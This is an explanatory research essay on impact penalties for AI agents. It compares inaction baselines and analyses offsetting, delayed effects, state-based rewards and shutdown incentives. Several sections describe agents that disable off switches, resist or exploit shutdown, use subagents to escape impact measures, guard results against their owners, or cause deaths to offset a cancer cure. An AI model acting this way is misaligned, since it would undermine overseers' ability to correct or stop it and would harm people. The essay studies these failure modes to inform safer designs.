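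The penalty weight also had to be set carefully, because the agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with a baseline action but adjusts the weight while the agent runs, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Effects that arrive later

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high building. One step later, the vase is in the air, while in the baseline it is still in the agent's hand, but it is whole in both cases. At every later step, the vase keeps falling whether or not the agent does anything, so when it hits the ground, it does so in the baseline too. A penalty that compares only the vase's condition is therefore zero throughout.

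An inaction rollout corrects this. After each action, the agent uses a model to simulate doing nothing for some number of steps, once from the current state and once from the baseline state. The penalty compares the two simulated futures. After the agent drops the vase, the vase breaks in the future simulated from the current state but stays in the agent's hand in the one simulated from the baseline. The agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase as soon as it lets go.

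A measure based on the agent's options would detect some of these effects without a rollout, because a vase that the agent can no longer catch is already lost. But it misses others, as the Correction board shows. There, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the off switch. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once makes 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points attainable. Waiting one step makes 249 attainable, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. In a rollout, the agent has to keep waiting until it shuts down, so the penalty covers the whole difference. The stepwise agent with rollouts passed Correction, and the agent without a model failed it.

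### The door and the red light

With rollouts, the agent receives the whole penalty for a delayed effect when it sets the effect in motion. If it can still prevent the effect after that, it has no reason to, because it has already received the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house.

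Suppose the deviation between two worlds is 10 if the vase is broken in one and whole in the other, and 0 otherwise. When the agent opens the door, the simulated future contains a broken vase, because an agent that does nothing more leaves the door open. The vase would have stayed whole if the agent had stayed inside and done nothing, so the agent receives a penalty of 10.

The agent now stands outside and can walk on or close the door. If it walks on, the vase breaks, but the vase would also have broken had the agent stood still, so the penalty is zero. If it closes the door, the vase survives, whereas it would have broken had the agent stood still. A measure that counts only losses gives no penalty for this improvement, while one that also counts gains adds another penalty of 10 for saving the vase.

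| What the agent does | Stepwise, losses only | Stepwise, gains and losses | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 10 | 10 | 10 for each step with a broken vase |
| Closes the door | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Closing the door takes an extra step, which delays the reward at the store, so under the stepwise baseline the agent leaves the door open. The initial inaction baseline is a state in which the vase is whole, so closing the door removes the penalty.

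The stepwise baseline also discourages harmless trips. If the reward for reaching the store were only 8, the stepwise agent would stay at home, because the penalty for opening the door is 10 even if the agent plans to close it again. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent would go to the store and close the door behind it if the delay reduced its reward by less than the penalty.

In Krakovna's other example, an agent drives a car and earns a reward for reaching the end of a straight road. The agent has to accelerate first, and the car then keeps its speed unless the agent acts. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light.

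When the car accelerates, the rollout continues at the same speed, through the light and into the pedestrian, while in the baseline the car remains parked. The agent receives the penalty for the collision at this point, long before reaching the light. Once the car is moving, the default is to keep driving, so running the light adds no penalty, while braking probably would. The best policy is therefore to run the light. In the initial inaction baseline, the car still never leaves, so hitting the pedestrian adds to the penalty and stopping avoids it.

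A pigeon that flies off as the car approaches is also a delayed effect of accelerating. Krakovna relies on the deviation measure to distinguish the pigeon from the pedestrian, since killing a person closes off many more possibilities than startling a bird. The baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and the measure should determine how strong that reason is.

Turner replied to the driving problem in a footnote to *Attainable Utility Preservation*. He thought the problem was the policy used for the rollout, not the stepwise comparison. If "doing nothing" in a moving car meant braking for obstacles, the simulated car would stop at the light. The penalty for a collision would then apply to running the light instead of to accelerating.

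This would work for the car, but someone has to write the braking policy. Fixing the door example the same way would require a default policy that closes doors in windy weather. The baseline would then no longer be simply what happens by default, and the designer would have to foresee the hazards of each environment, which an impact penalty should make unnecessary.

Closing the door and braking at the light are both examples of offsetting that the designer wants. The stepwise baseline does not count anything the agent did before its last action, so it removes the incentive for both wanted and unwanted offsetting. Krakovna calls this a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting, and she returns to the initial inaction baseline because of it. Lindner and colleagues later called for a new baseline instead.

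### Restarting the baseline after each reward

For designers who cannot rewrite the reward, Krakovna suggested a hybrid of the two inaction baselines. It starts as the initial inaction baseline but resets to the current state each time the agent receives a task reward. After a reset, the baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since its last reward. This baseline still includes natural changes, so they don't count against the agent.

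The hybrid removes the incentive to destroy the vase. In the 20-step example, the agent lifts the vase at step 3 and receives 50 points, and the baseline restarts with the vase rescued. If the agent keeps holding the vase, the world matches the baseline from then on, and the agent keeps all 50 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase is broken from step 9, the world differs from the baseline for 12 steps, and the total falls to 38. Under the original baseline, putting the vase back raised the total by 12 points.

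The agent also closes the door on its way to the store. Its only reward comes at the store, so until then the comparison is with a house where nobody opened the door. If the wind were slow and the vase were still standing when the agent reached the store, the reward would restart the baseline with the door open. The vase would later break in both worlds, and the agent would avoid the penalty. Krakovna therefore adds inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. If the agent left the door open, the rollout at the store shows the vase breaking, and the agent is penalized. In the vase example, the same rollout adds a one-time penalty for the rescue, but the penalty is the same whether the agent later holds the vase or puts it back.

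Krakovna assumes that the task reward is sparse, meaning the agent rarely receives it, and contains no shaping terms. If the designer adds a point for stepping outside, to help the agent learn the way, the baseline restarts on the doorstep with the door open, and the agent has no further reason to close it. With a reward at every step, the baseline would restart at every step and become the stepwise baseline.

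The hybrid can fail even when both assumptions hold. Suppose a robot receives its only reward when a sofa is inside the house, and it cannot close the front door until the sofa is through. When the robot receives the reward, the baseline restarts with the door open. The rollout penalizes the robot for whatever the open door will lead to, and as in the store example, the penalty applies whether or not the robot closes the door afterwards. The hybrid works for clean-up that the agent can finish before it receives the reward. A state-based reward combined with an initial inaction baseline would still encourage the robot to close the door.

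Like the stepwise baseline, the hybrid does not stop an agent from repeating a task to collect the reward again. Krakovna proposed the hybrid without testing it.

### What the initial inaction baseline costs

The state-based remedy keeps the initial inaction baseline, which has its own difficulties. One is that the same state can have different penalties depending on how much time has passed. Suppose the agent lifts the vase at step 2 and holds it. At step 3, the vase would still be whole without the agent, so the penalty is 0. At step 10, the agent is in the same place with the same whole vase, but without the agent the vase would have broken by then, so the penalty is 1.

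Standard reinforcement learning methods rely on the Markov property, which here means that the penalty depends only on the latest states and action, not on how the agent got there or how long it took. The stepwise baseline has this property because it depends only on the previous state. A designer could restore the property for the initial inaction baseline by adding a clock to the state, but a table of values for a 20-step episode would then be 20 times as large.

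Krakovna suggested two other ways. In one, the designer simulates inaction from the start of the episode, picks a single state from that simulation and uses it as the baseline throughout. The baseline then no longer depends on the time step, but fixing it brings back some of the problems of the starting-state baseline. In the vase example, the vase is broken in 17 of the 20 simulated steps. If the designer picks one of those, even an intact vase at step 1 counts as a deviation, and an agent could reduce its penalty by smashing the vase before the belt does. If she picks one of the other three, the agent has a reason to save the vase even when its task has nothing to do with vases.

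In the other version, the agent receives one penalty at the start of the episode. The designer simulates the agent's policy and a policy of doing nothing for the same number of steps, a number she may choose at random, and compares the two resulting states. The two states are therefore from the same time step. But she needs a model that predicts the results of every action, whereas an inaction rollout needs only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing. The penalty also depends on the whole policy, so it is harder to use with algorithms that learn from one step at a time.

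Chance events cause a further problem. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90 per cent. The baseline therefore has to show what the person would have done on this occasion, not an average over all the possibilities. A designer can do this in a simulator by running the actual and baseline worlds from the same random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it outside one. The stepwise baseline starts from the real previous state, so both sides of the comparison share the same chance events up to then, although its rollouts still have to predict what comes next.

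### Agents that restrict their own choices

Stuart Armstrong, co-author of an early paper on low-impact AI, raised a different objection. He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit what it can do later. In his example, a robot earns a reward for standing on a blue button. The penalty measures changes in its ability to reach a red button, which it earns no reward for pressing.

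Suppose the robot starts seven squares from the red button, and the direct route to the blue button passes within three squares of it. With γ = 0.9, the red button is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, from the starting square and 0.9³, or about 0.73, from the nearest point on the route. The initial inaction baseline compares the robot with one that never moved, so the penalty at that point is about 0.25. If it could, the robot would give something up to first block itself from turning towards the red button, even though it was never going to press it. If the block lasted long enough, the button would always be at least seven moves away, and the penalty would shrink or disappear.

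The stepwise baseline has the same defect. Each step towards the red button incurs a small penalty, because the robot is closer to the button than if it had stood still. If the robot blocks itself, it incurs a single penalty and can then walk straight to the blue button with almost no further penalty. Armstrong found that this could beat both the direct route and a long detour.

In a follow-up, he traced the inconsistency to the deviation measure. It arises when the measure depends on what the agent could achieve with its available actions, because the agent can then change the measure's value by removing actions. If the penalty depends only on the world, for example on the number of whole vases, it works like an ordinary reward and the agent gains nothing by restricting itself. This holds for both baselines. But relative reachability and attainable utility, the measures used in most of these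 experiments, both depend on what the agent can still do.

Armstrong did find a difference between the baselines when an agent can build another agent (a subagent) to act for it. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that under the stepwise baseline, a subagent completely undermines every impact measure. Once the subagent exists, the original agent can stand still while the subagent does the work. The baseline also assumes that the original agent stands still, so the actual and baseline worlds match and the penalty is zero. A rollout could add a penalty for building the subagent, but only once and only for the effects the simulation predicted.

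Under initial inaction, the baseline world contains no subagent, so whatever the subagent changes still counts as a deviation, and building one does not reduce the penalty. Armstrong limits this result to non-indexical measures, which describe the world without referring to what a particular agent can do.

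## Whether a reward can name everything a task is for

The state-based remedy requires the designer to specify which states count as a completed task. Lindner and colleagues doubted in 2021 that a designer can always do this. They agree with Krakovna about which effects an agent should undo, but they find both inaction baselines inadequate because one allows all offsetting and the other allows none.

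They don't think rewarding every completed state is enough. A reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be high enough to make it accept side effects. Many tasks have no completed state, and a lasting reward gives the agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown. They conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem and that designers need a new baseline that allows only desirable offsetting.

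They also argue more broadly that, in all but simple tasks, nobody can assign a reward to every consequence, and that the agent may gain by reversing any consequence the designer leaves out.

### Curing cancer and keeping the death rate constant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, gives an extreme example in Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Low impact*. Someone asks a very capable AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI treats the world's death rate as one of the quantities it should leave unchanged, so after curing cancer it acts to keep the yearly number of deaths constant.

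Suppose 60 million people die each year, 10 million of them from cancer. Curing cancer lowers the total to 50 million, and under the initial inaction baseline, that difference of 10 million adds to the penalty every year. If the designer rewards the AI for each year in which nobody has cancer, the AI can bring the total back to 60 million by killing 10 million other people. It loses no reward by doing so, because the reward depends only on whether anyone has cancer, not on how many people die.

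A more detailed penalty would not solve this. If the penalty tracked each person separately, killing strangers would only add 10 million more differences. But every cured patient would still count as a difference, which the AI could remove by killing the patient in some other way.

The designer can extend the reward to cover the lives saved, but then other consequences remain unprotected.

| The AI earns its reward for each year in which | What it could still undo without losing reward |
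|---|---|
| Nobody has cancer | The lives saved, by causing other deaths |
| At most 50 million people die | The growth in population, by preventing births |
| At most 50 million people die and births do not fall | What the survivors do with their lives, by confining them at home |

She could also go too far by rewarding the AI more the further deaths fell below 60 million, without a limit. It would then have a reason to prevent deaths unrelated to cancer, for example by keeping people off the roads.

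Defenders of the remedy can reply that the list doesn't have to contain every consequence in the chain. A reward for fewer deaths also protects the cure, because keeping deaths down would be hard if cancer returned. The designer therefore does best to name the consequence she ultimately wants, just as she should reward an intact vase rather than a vase off the belt. This shortens the list, but the list still omits consequences beyond the one she names.

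Arbital suggests that a short list of permitted consequences might be enough in normal operation. The designer would permit people to feel healthier and a larger population to use more resources, and the AI would minimize all other effects. The impact measure could also rank a plan's large effects so that human operators could examine them before the AI acts. Ten million extra deaths would appear near the top of that ranking even if nobody had thought to include them in the reward.

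The missing information could also go into the penalty. In a method Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020, the agent gets its full extra reward if it could do at least as well on future tasks as it could have done from the baseline, so it isn't penalized for creating new possibilities. But the method draws future tasks uniformly from all possible states, including states in which the cured patients are dead. Those states take longer to reach while the patients are alive, so the agent still loses a little reward by saving them. The designer would have to give such tasks less weight, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

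On AXRP, Krakovna said an impact measure probably cannot be useful without some information about what people value. She thought keeping this information in a separate part of the reward might at least make it easier to interpret. Someone still has to supply the information, wherever it is kept.

### How much damage a reward will buy

We can test the objection about the size of the reward on the vase. A reward of 3 per step comes to 51 over 17 steps, close to the single reward of 50. Suppose the agent can reach the vase only by knocking over a lamp, which adds D points to the total penalty whatever the agent does next. The agent rescues the vase if doing so leaves its total above the 0 it would get by doing nothing.

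| Reward and baseline | Largest D the agent accepts | Vase at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50 once, initial inaction | 45 | Broken |
| 50 once, stepwise inaction | 49 | Intact |
| 3 per step, initial inaction | 34 | Intact |
| 1.1 per step, initial inaction | 1.7 | Intact |

The event-based reward therefore allows more damage than a state-based reward of about the same size. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent avoids 12 points of penalty by putting the vase back, which leaves room for 12 points of penalty from the lamp. The stepwise baseline penalizes a permanent effect only once, so a limit of 49 may allow much worse damage than it would under initial inaction. Any reward large enough to make a task worthwhile can also outweigh penalties for side effects.

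In this example, the designer doesn't need a high reward to prevent undoing, and with a reward of 1.1 per step the agent accepts almost no damage. As with the open cupboard, the agent also has no reason to leave a side effect in place if it can easily avoid it.

The objection is stronger when the designer has to set the reward higher than the task requires. In the earlier case where the penalty rises by 0.25 at every step, the reward has to exceed 4.25 per step to protect the vase until the end. That is enough for the step with the largest penalty, but more than enough for all the others. At that level the agent earns 72.25 in total, while the penalty for the rescue totals only 38.25. The remaining 34 points can offset penalties for side effects.

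The designer may also set the reward too high because she doesn't know the penalty exactly. Lindner and colleagues note that designers often start with a heavy penalty weight and reduce it until the agent does the task. If they reduce it by a fixed amount each time, they may jump from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it does harm. Raising the reward carries the same risk. If a designer raises it from 0.5 per step to 1.5, the agent goes from attempting no rescue to carrying out one that can include up to 8.5 points of other damage.

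In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) still consider the choice of weight an open problem. They add that a designer may not notice when she has left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that she doesn't.

In long episodes, state-based rewards can lead an agent to accept larger temporary side effects. Over 200 steps, an agent that receives 3 points per step for the vase has 394 points left after the penalty for the rescue, so it would accept a 300-point penalty for a brief side effect, such as cutting off the building's electricity for a few steps. An agent with a single reward of 50 points would not, because it would still have only 45 points left after the rescue penalty. For permanent damage, the limit under the state-based reward stays at 2 points per step however long the episode lasts, because the penalty grows along with the reward.

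A lasting reward also gives the agent a reason to guard the result. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a visitor will break the vase just after the agent rescues it. In the 20-step episode with 3 points per step, the agent would lose 34 points if that happened, so it would accept a penalty of up to 3.4 points to keep the visitor out. An agent that has already received a single reward has no such reason, and under initial inaction it would gain if the visitor broke the vase. The designer may well want her agent to take reasonable care of the vase, but she has to decide how much trouble it may cause in doing so.

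### Tasks without a completed state

Lindner and colleagues also object that some tasks have no state that marks their completion, and the agent instead earns rewards at various points during the episode.

For many of these tasks, the designer can reward a condition that should always hold. A maintenance robot that has to keep a pump running never finishes its work, but the designer can reward it for each step at which the pump runs. Rewarding each repair would instead give the robot a reason to break the pump, as with the cleaning agent and its dirt.

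A delivery robot is a harder case. Suppose it earns 10 points for each parcel it delivers, and each delivered parcel adds 1 point per step to the penalty, because without the robot the parcel would still be in the depot. If the robot delivers a parcel with 100 steps left in its shift and leaves it there, it ends up with −90 points. If it returns the parcel to the depot after two steps, it ends up with 8.

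The designer could instead give the robot 1.5 points per step for each parcel that is at its address. The robot then gains a net 0.5 points per step by leaving the parcel alone. But customers move their parcels. If a customer sets out to take a birthday present to a friend, the robot will lose the reward while the penalty continues, so it has a reason to stop the customer from leaving with the parcel.

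A better condition is that the customer has received the parcel and the robot has not taken it back. This condition depends on past events, so the designer has to include a delivery record in the state description. The robot could still satisfy it by handing the parcel over and then helping somebody else steal it.

Late deliveries cause another problem. A parcel delivered three steps before the end of the shift earns only 1.5 points after the penalty. If the trip would use 5 points' worth of energy, the robot leaves the parcel in the depot, although the same trip would have earned 50 points at the start of the shift. The designer can correct this by combining the two kinds of reward, with 10 points for the first delivery of each parcel and 1.5 points for every step afterwards. The 10 points more than offset the energy used, and the running reward outweighs the penalty. The robot can't earn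 the 10 points twice for the same parcel because its first delivery is recorded.

A running condition can therefore replace the missing end state here, but the designer has to think about what happens to the parcel after the robot has left. A suitable condition is harder to find for the chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues describe, where an AI system earns a reward in proportion to the rate of production. They use the example to make a point about toxic waste, but it raises a problem for the finished chemical too. The designer can already reward the production rate at every step, but if the penalty counts the finished chemical as a change, the system can make the chemical, collect the reward and then destroy it. A reward for the amount in storage would prevent this, but it would also discourage the system from shipping anything. To protect the plant's purpose, the reward would have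 to take into account whether the chemical reaches customers.

### Checking that the task is still complete

A designer who rewards the agent at every step has to keep checking that the task is complete, and some conditions, such as the cleanliness of the floor in Russell and Norvig's example, are hard to observe. In Space Daily's *How robots can tell how clean is clean*, Thejus Pathmakumar of the Singapore University of Technology and Design says there is no standard for estimating cleanliness. His team built a sensor that presses white adhesive tape onto the floor and scans it for dirt. The sensor measures one spot at a time, so checking a whole floor at every step would take far more work than weighing a dustbag.

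The designer can reduce the work of checking by checking only at random steps. A reward of 30 on a randomly chosen tenth of the steps has the same expected total as a reward of 3 on every step. The agent must not be able to predict the checks, or a cleaning robot could tidy up just before each one. For a vase that nobody can mend, a single check at the end is enough, because a vase that is whole then has been whole all along.

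Mistakes in the checks raise the reward that the designer needs. Suppose that a sensor reports an intact vase as broken in a fraction e of cases and a broken vase as intact in a fraction f. With a penalty of 1 per step, holding the vase is worth r(1 − e) − 1 per step and a broken vase is worth rf. The agent keeps the vase if

r(1 − e − f) > 1

If both error rates are 10 per cent, the reward has to exceed 1.25. If the designer knows only that the two rates add up to at most 50 per cent, the reward has to exceed 2 to be safe. If the sensor then turns out to be perfect, the agent has at least 17 spare points to use on side effects over the 17 steps. Poor observation therefore makes the objection about the size of the reward more serious.

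Defenders can point out that the penalty also depends on observing the world at every step. A designer who can compare the current state with the baseline in enough detail can already tell whether the vase is intact. This holds in a gridworld, where the program has a complete description of the state, but it may not hold in larger environments. In the SafeLife study, the researchers could compute a penalty from a single number that summarized the agent's view, but they could not have used that number to tell whether a particular pattern was intact.

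### Other ways to protect the consequences of a task

Lindner and colleagues sketch their own baseline for tasks with a goal state. It uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each cause to its direct effects, called its children. The designer marks the goal state, and the baseline discourages the agent from interfering with the goal's children while allowing it to undo other effects. In the cancer example, the fall in deaths is a child of the cure, so the agent should not interfere with it. An open front door is not a child of reaching the store, so the agent may close it. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks without a goal state.

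The designer would no longer have to list the consequences in the reward, but she would need a graph that contains them. Taken literally, the proposal also protects only direct effects. If the larger population is a child of the fall in deaths in the graph, rather than of the cure, the AI could still prevent births.

Exempting every later effect of a task from the side-effect penalty would exempt too much. In an example from Arbital, an AI has to paint all cars pink, and the designer exempts all further consequences of the task because she wants people to notice the new colour. The AI then uses pink nanomachines that keep copying themselves after the cars are painted, and the penalty doesn't cover their spread because it is also a consequence of the task. The designer could instead exempt only the consequences that most ways of painting a car would have. But if an AI had to shut down a nuclear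 plant, the same rule would exempt the radioactivity that a typical shutdown releases, and she wants the AI to release as little as possible.

Another option is to include the desired result in the baseline. *low impact versus low side effects* considers comparing the world with a set of worlds that have no cancer and no terrible side effects. Saving lives would then bring the world closer to the baseline. The danger is that if the AI cannot reach any of these worlds, it has to trade off different departures from them, and people might not like the trade. It might, for example, find that controlling everyone's brain is the easiest way to get closer.

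Naiff and Goel propose a compromise between the two inaction baselines, in which the agent plans for a limited number of steps and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. This allows it to undo recent effects but not old ones. They argue that undoing old effects is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that depend on them.

A shorter period reduces the incentive to destroy the vase. Suppose the agent in the vase example receives 50 points once and the comparison restarts every 10 steps. Holding the vase incurs a penalty at steps 4 to 10, for a total of 7 points, while putting it back still loses 5. The gain from destroying the vase falls from 12 points to 2, and with a period of 8 steps it disappears. But with a short period, the comparison also misses slow harm, such as a vase that the wind knocks over only after the comparison has restarted.

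*All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) instead uses a penalty whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. At each step, the agent loses points for any increase in the deviation and gets points back for any decrease, so temporary changes cancel out, as they do in potential-based shaping. In the vase example, the agent would lose 1 point instead of 17 for holding the vase until the end. It would still gain that point by breaking the vase at the last moment, so the designer would need to reward the result as well.

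The designer could do so with a much smaller reward, however. A reward just above 1 for a vase that is whole at the end would be enough in an episode of any length, because discounting shrinks the reward and the penalty equally. With the ordinary penalty and a discount factor of 0.99, the same kind of reward had to exceed 618 in a 200-step episode. But the agent would not be penalized for temporary harm, and the consequences that the designer forgot to reward would remain unprotected. An AI that had cured cancer could let the death rate fall for years and bring it back up just before the final comparison.

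## Whether lasting pay gives an agent reasons to resist shutdown

An agent that earns a reward at every step after finishing its task loses the remaining rewards if someone switches it off. Lindner and colleagues therefore object that a state-based reward gives the agent a new incentive to prevent shutdown.

In the vase example, the agent gains r points and loses 1 at each step with a rescued vase, so a shutdown with m steps left deprives it of m(r − 1) points. With r = 3 and ten steps left, it would miss out on 20 points, so it scores higher by preventing the shutdown if doing so adds less than 20 points to its penalty. In a 200-step episode, a shutdown after step 10 would deprive it of 380 points.

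An agent that received a single reward of 50 for lifting the vase can gain no further reward, but under the initial inaction baseline it still loses 1 point per step. A shutdown with ten steps left therefore prevents a loss of 10 points. If the agent could switch itself off right after the rescue, it would keep all 50 points, compared with 45 for putting the vase back. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a similar case from Martin and colleagues, in which every reward is negative except for a reward of zero at shutdown, so the optimal agent shuts down as soon as it can.

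Before the rescue, both agents have a reason to avoid shutdown, because the event-based agent would lose its 50 points and the state-based agent would lose all its later reward. After the rescue, only the state-based agent still has a reason, which lasts until the end of the episode. This reason is stronger the more the reward exceeds the penalty. With r = 1.1, the agent would lose only 1 point if it were shut down with ten steps left, but a designer who doesn't know the exact penalty may need a wider margin.

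### What the agent earns after shutdown

These figures assume that the reward and the penalty both stop when the agent does. Lindner and colleagues don't discuss other ways of counting them, but the arithmetic in the vase example suggests that their objection depends on this assumption.

Suppose the agent has put the rescued vase on a shelf, where it will stay intact without help. Someone then switches the agent off with ten steps left. With r = 3, the agent would have earned 20 more points by staying on.

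| Scoring after shutdown | Points for the last ten steps | Effect of shutdown on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and penalty both stop | 0 | Loses 20 |
| Reward and penalty both continue | 20 | None |
| Only the reward continues | 30 | Gains 10 |
| Only the penalty continues | −10 | Loses 30 |

The agent is also indifferent to shutdown if the designer scores the world only once, at step 20. With a reward of L for an intact vase and a single penalty of 1 for the difference from the baseline, the agent scores L − 1 whether or not it is still running.

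In ordinary reinforcement learning, an episode that ends early brings no further reward, as in the first row. The second row applies only if the designer keeps observing the vase after the agent stops and includes the later scores in its training. Even then, the agent is indifferent to shutdown only if the finished task stays finished without it. A robot that would drop the vase when it lost power would still lose reward by shutting down, and so would one that has to keep a pump running.

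A designer could instead compensate the agent with reward when it shuts down. Under utility indifference, a principle proposed by Armstrong, the agent receives at shutdown the reward it expected from continuing, which is 20 points here. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) identifies a weakness in a simple version of this rule, which bases the compensation on what the agent expects once it is in a state where someone can press the button. Suppose the agent expects 20 points if it stays out of the room with the button, but only 15 once it is inside. Shutting down there would earn it 15, so it does better to stay out. A different version bases the compensation on what the agent would earn if it avoided shutdown altogether.

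### The off-switch game

Lindner and colleagues support their objection by citing *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot has a plan whose value to a human is U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

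| Robot's choice | Value if the human presses the switch | Value if the human does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Propose the plan and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot tries to maximize value for the human but is uncertain what the human values. Suppose it gives the plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 6, because a rational human who knows the plan's value will stop a bad plan, making it worth 0 instead of −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

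The result changes if the robot is certain of U. Suppose it is sure the plan is worth 2, and the human mistakenly stops one good plan in ten. Waiting is then worth 1.8, so the robot does best to bypass the switch. The same happens if the robot treats the human as a part of the environment that presses the switch at random, whatever the plan's value.

The vase agent resembles the certain robot. Its reward for a whole vase is fixed, so it learns nothing new about the vase's value when its owner reaches for the switch. The game therefore supports the premise that such an agent has a reason to avoid a shutdown that would reduce its reward. But the same is true of an event-based agent that hasn't finished its task. The game has a single plan and no rewards after completion, so it does not test whether lasting rewards make resistance worse.

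It does suggest making the agent uncertain about its reward. An agent that thought the owner might no longer want the vase would have a reason to let her decide. But uncertainty is not always enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the off switch alone, but does not claim that uncertainty is sufficient.

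### Guarding the completed task

Even if the world is scored after shutdown, the agent still has a reason to guard the vase, from its owner as much as from a careless visitor. Suppose the owner decides after step 10 to smash it and use the pieces in a mosaic. The agent would lose 20 points over the last ten steps, so it would accept up to 20 points of extra penalty to stop her.

The incentive to resist shutdown can return if the agent could protect the vase by staying on. If there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will smash the vase as soon as the agent stops, the agent loses an average of 2 points from a shutdown with ten steps left. If its owner switches it off in order to smash the vase, it loses all 20. The agent also loses 20 points if scoring stops at shutdown, but then it has no reason to protect the vase from anything that happens later.

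The initial inaction baseline doesn't remove the incentive to guard the vase. It can stop an agent from taking sushi off a belt when its task doesn't involve sushi, but here the incentive comes from the task reward. Without the agent, the vase would have broken at step 4, so if the owner smashes it now, the world moves closer to the baseline. If the agent stops her, the vase still adds 1 point per step to the penalty, which the reward of 3 already outweighs. Only the other consequences of stopping her, such as a locked door, increase the penalty further.

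Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 test for interference would not detect this behaviour either, because it sets the task reward to zero. A penalty can pass that test even if the agent would still interfere to earn task reward.

The designer could make an exception and keep rewarding the agent if the owner chooses to break the vase. But the agent would then receive 3 points per step without the penalty of 1, so it would gain by persuading her to break it. Reducing the reward to 2 points per step after she breaks it would make the agent indifferent. The designer would need a similar exception for each legitimate way of ending the task's results, including giving the vase away or putting it back on the belt.

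### Impact penalties and the off switch

The side-effect penalty can give the agent a reason to leave its off switch alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested this on Turner and colleagues' Correction board in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). On that board, the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables its off switch.

The agent left the switch alone under every penalty with the starting-state baseline, probably because disabling the switch was irreversible. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that counted only losses, but not under the versions that counted both losses and gains.

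This is likely because an agent that has shut down can reach nothing, so one that stays on has more options than in the baseline, and only a measure that counts gains penalizes the extra options. However, Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains can make it harder for an agent to make desirable changes.

The same measures behaved differently on the other boards. In the Box test, an agent had to move a box to reach its goal and could push it into a corner from which it could never recover it. The results with the initial inaction baseline were:

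| Deviation measure | Keeps the vase whole | Leaves the switch alone | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | No | Yes | No |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | No | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all differences | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Yes | No | Yes |
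| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all differences | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all differences | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the measures passed all three tests. Those that counted all differences in reachability or attainable utility failed only because the agent put the vase back, which a state-based reward is meant to prevent. Combining one of these measures with a state-based reward might therefore pass all three tests, but the reward r must not be too high. Suppose staying on after disabling the switch adds k points per step to the penalty, and scoring stops at shutdown. The agent then gains r − 1 − k at each extra step. It keeps the vase whole and leaves the switch alone if r is between 1 and 1 + k.

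The experiment tested whether these agents resisted shutdown while they were still working on a task, not after they had completed it. The pattern also depended on how shutdown worked, and it did not hold on another board where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

### Theorems about power and shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines whether avoiding shutdown is best for most possible rewards. It defines power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. Its theorems concern optimal policies in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. Shutdown is represented as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

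Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of shuffling its values among the states. By "most" reward functions, they mean most of these shuffled versions. Suppose an agent can remain forever in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time, it does best to shut down only when shutdown receives the 4, which happens in a quarter of the shuffles. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown.

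In this model the agent keeps receiving the terminal state's reward forever, even after shutdown. If a designer rewards every state with a whole vase, "agent on, vase whole" and "agent off, vase whole" earn the same reward. Leaving aside the penalty, an agent that has secured the vase is indifferent between them. The theorem allows such exceptions because it concerns most shuffled rewards, not all of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but say it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to generalize.

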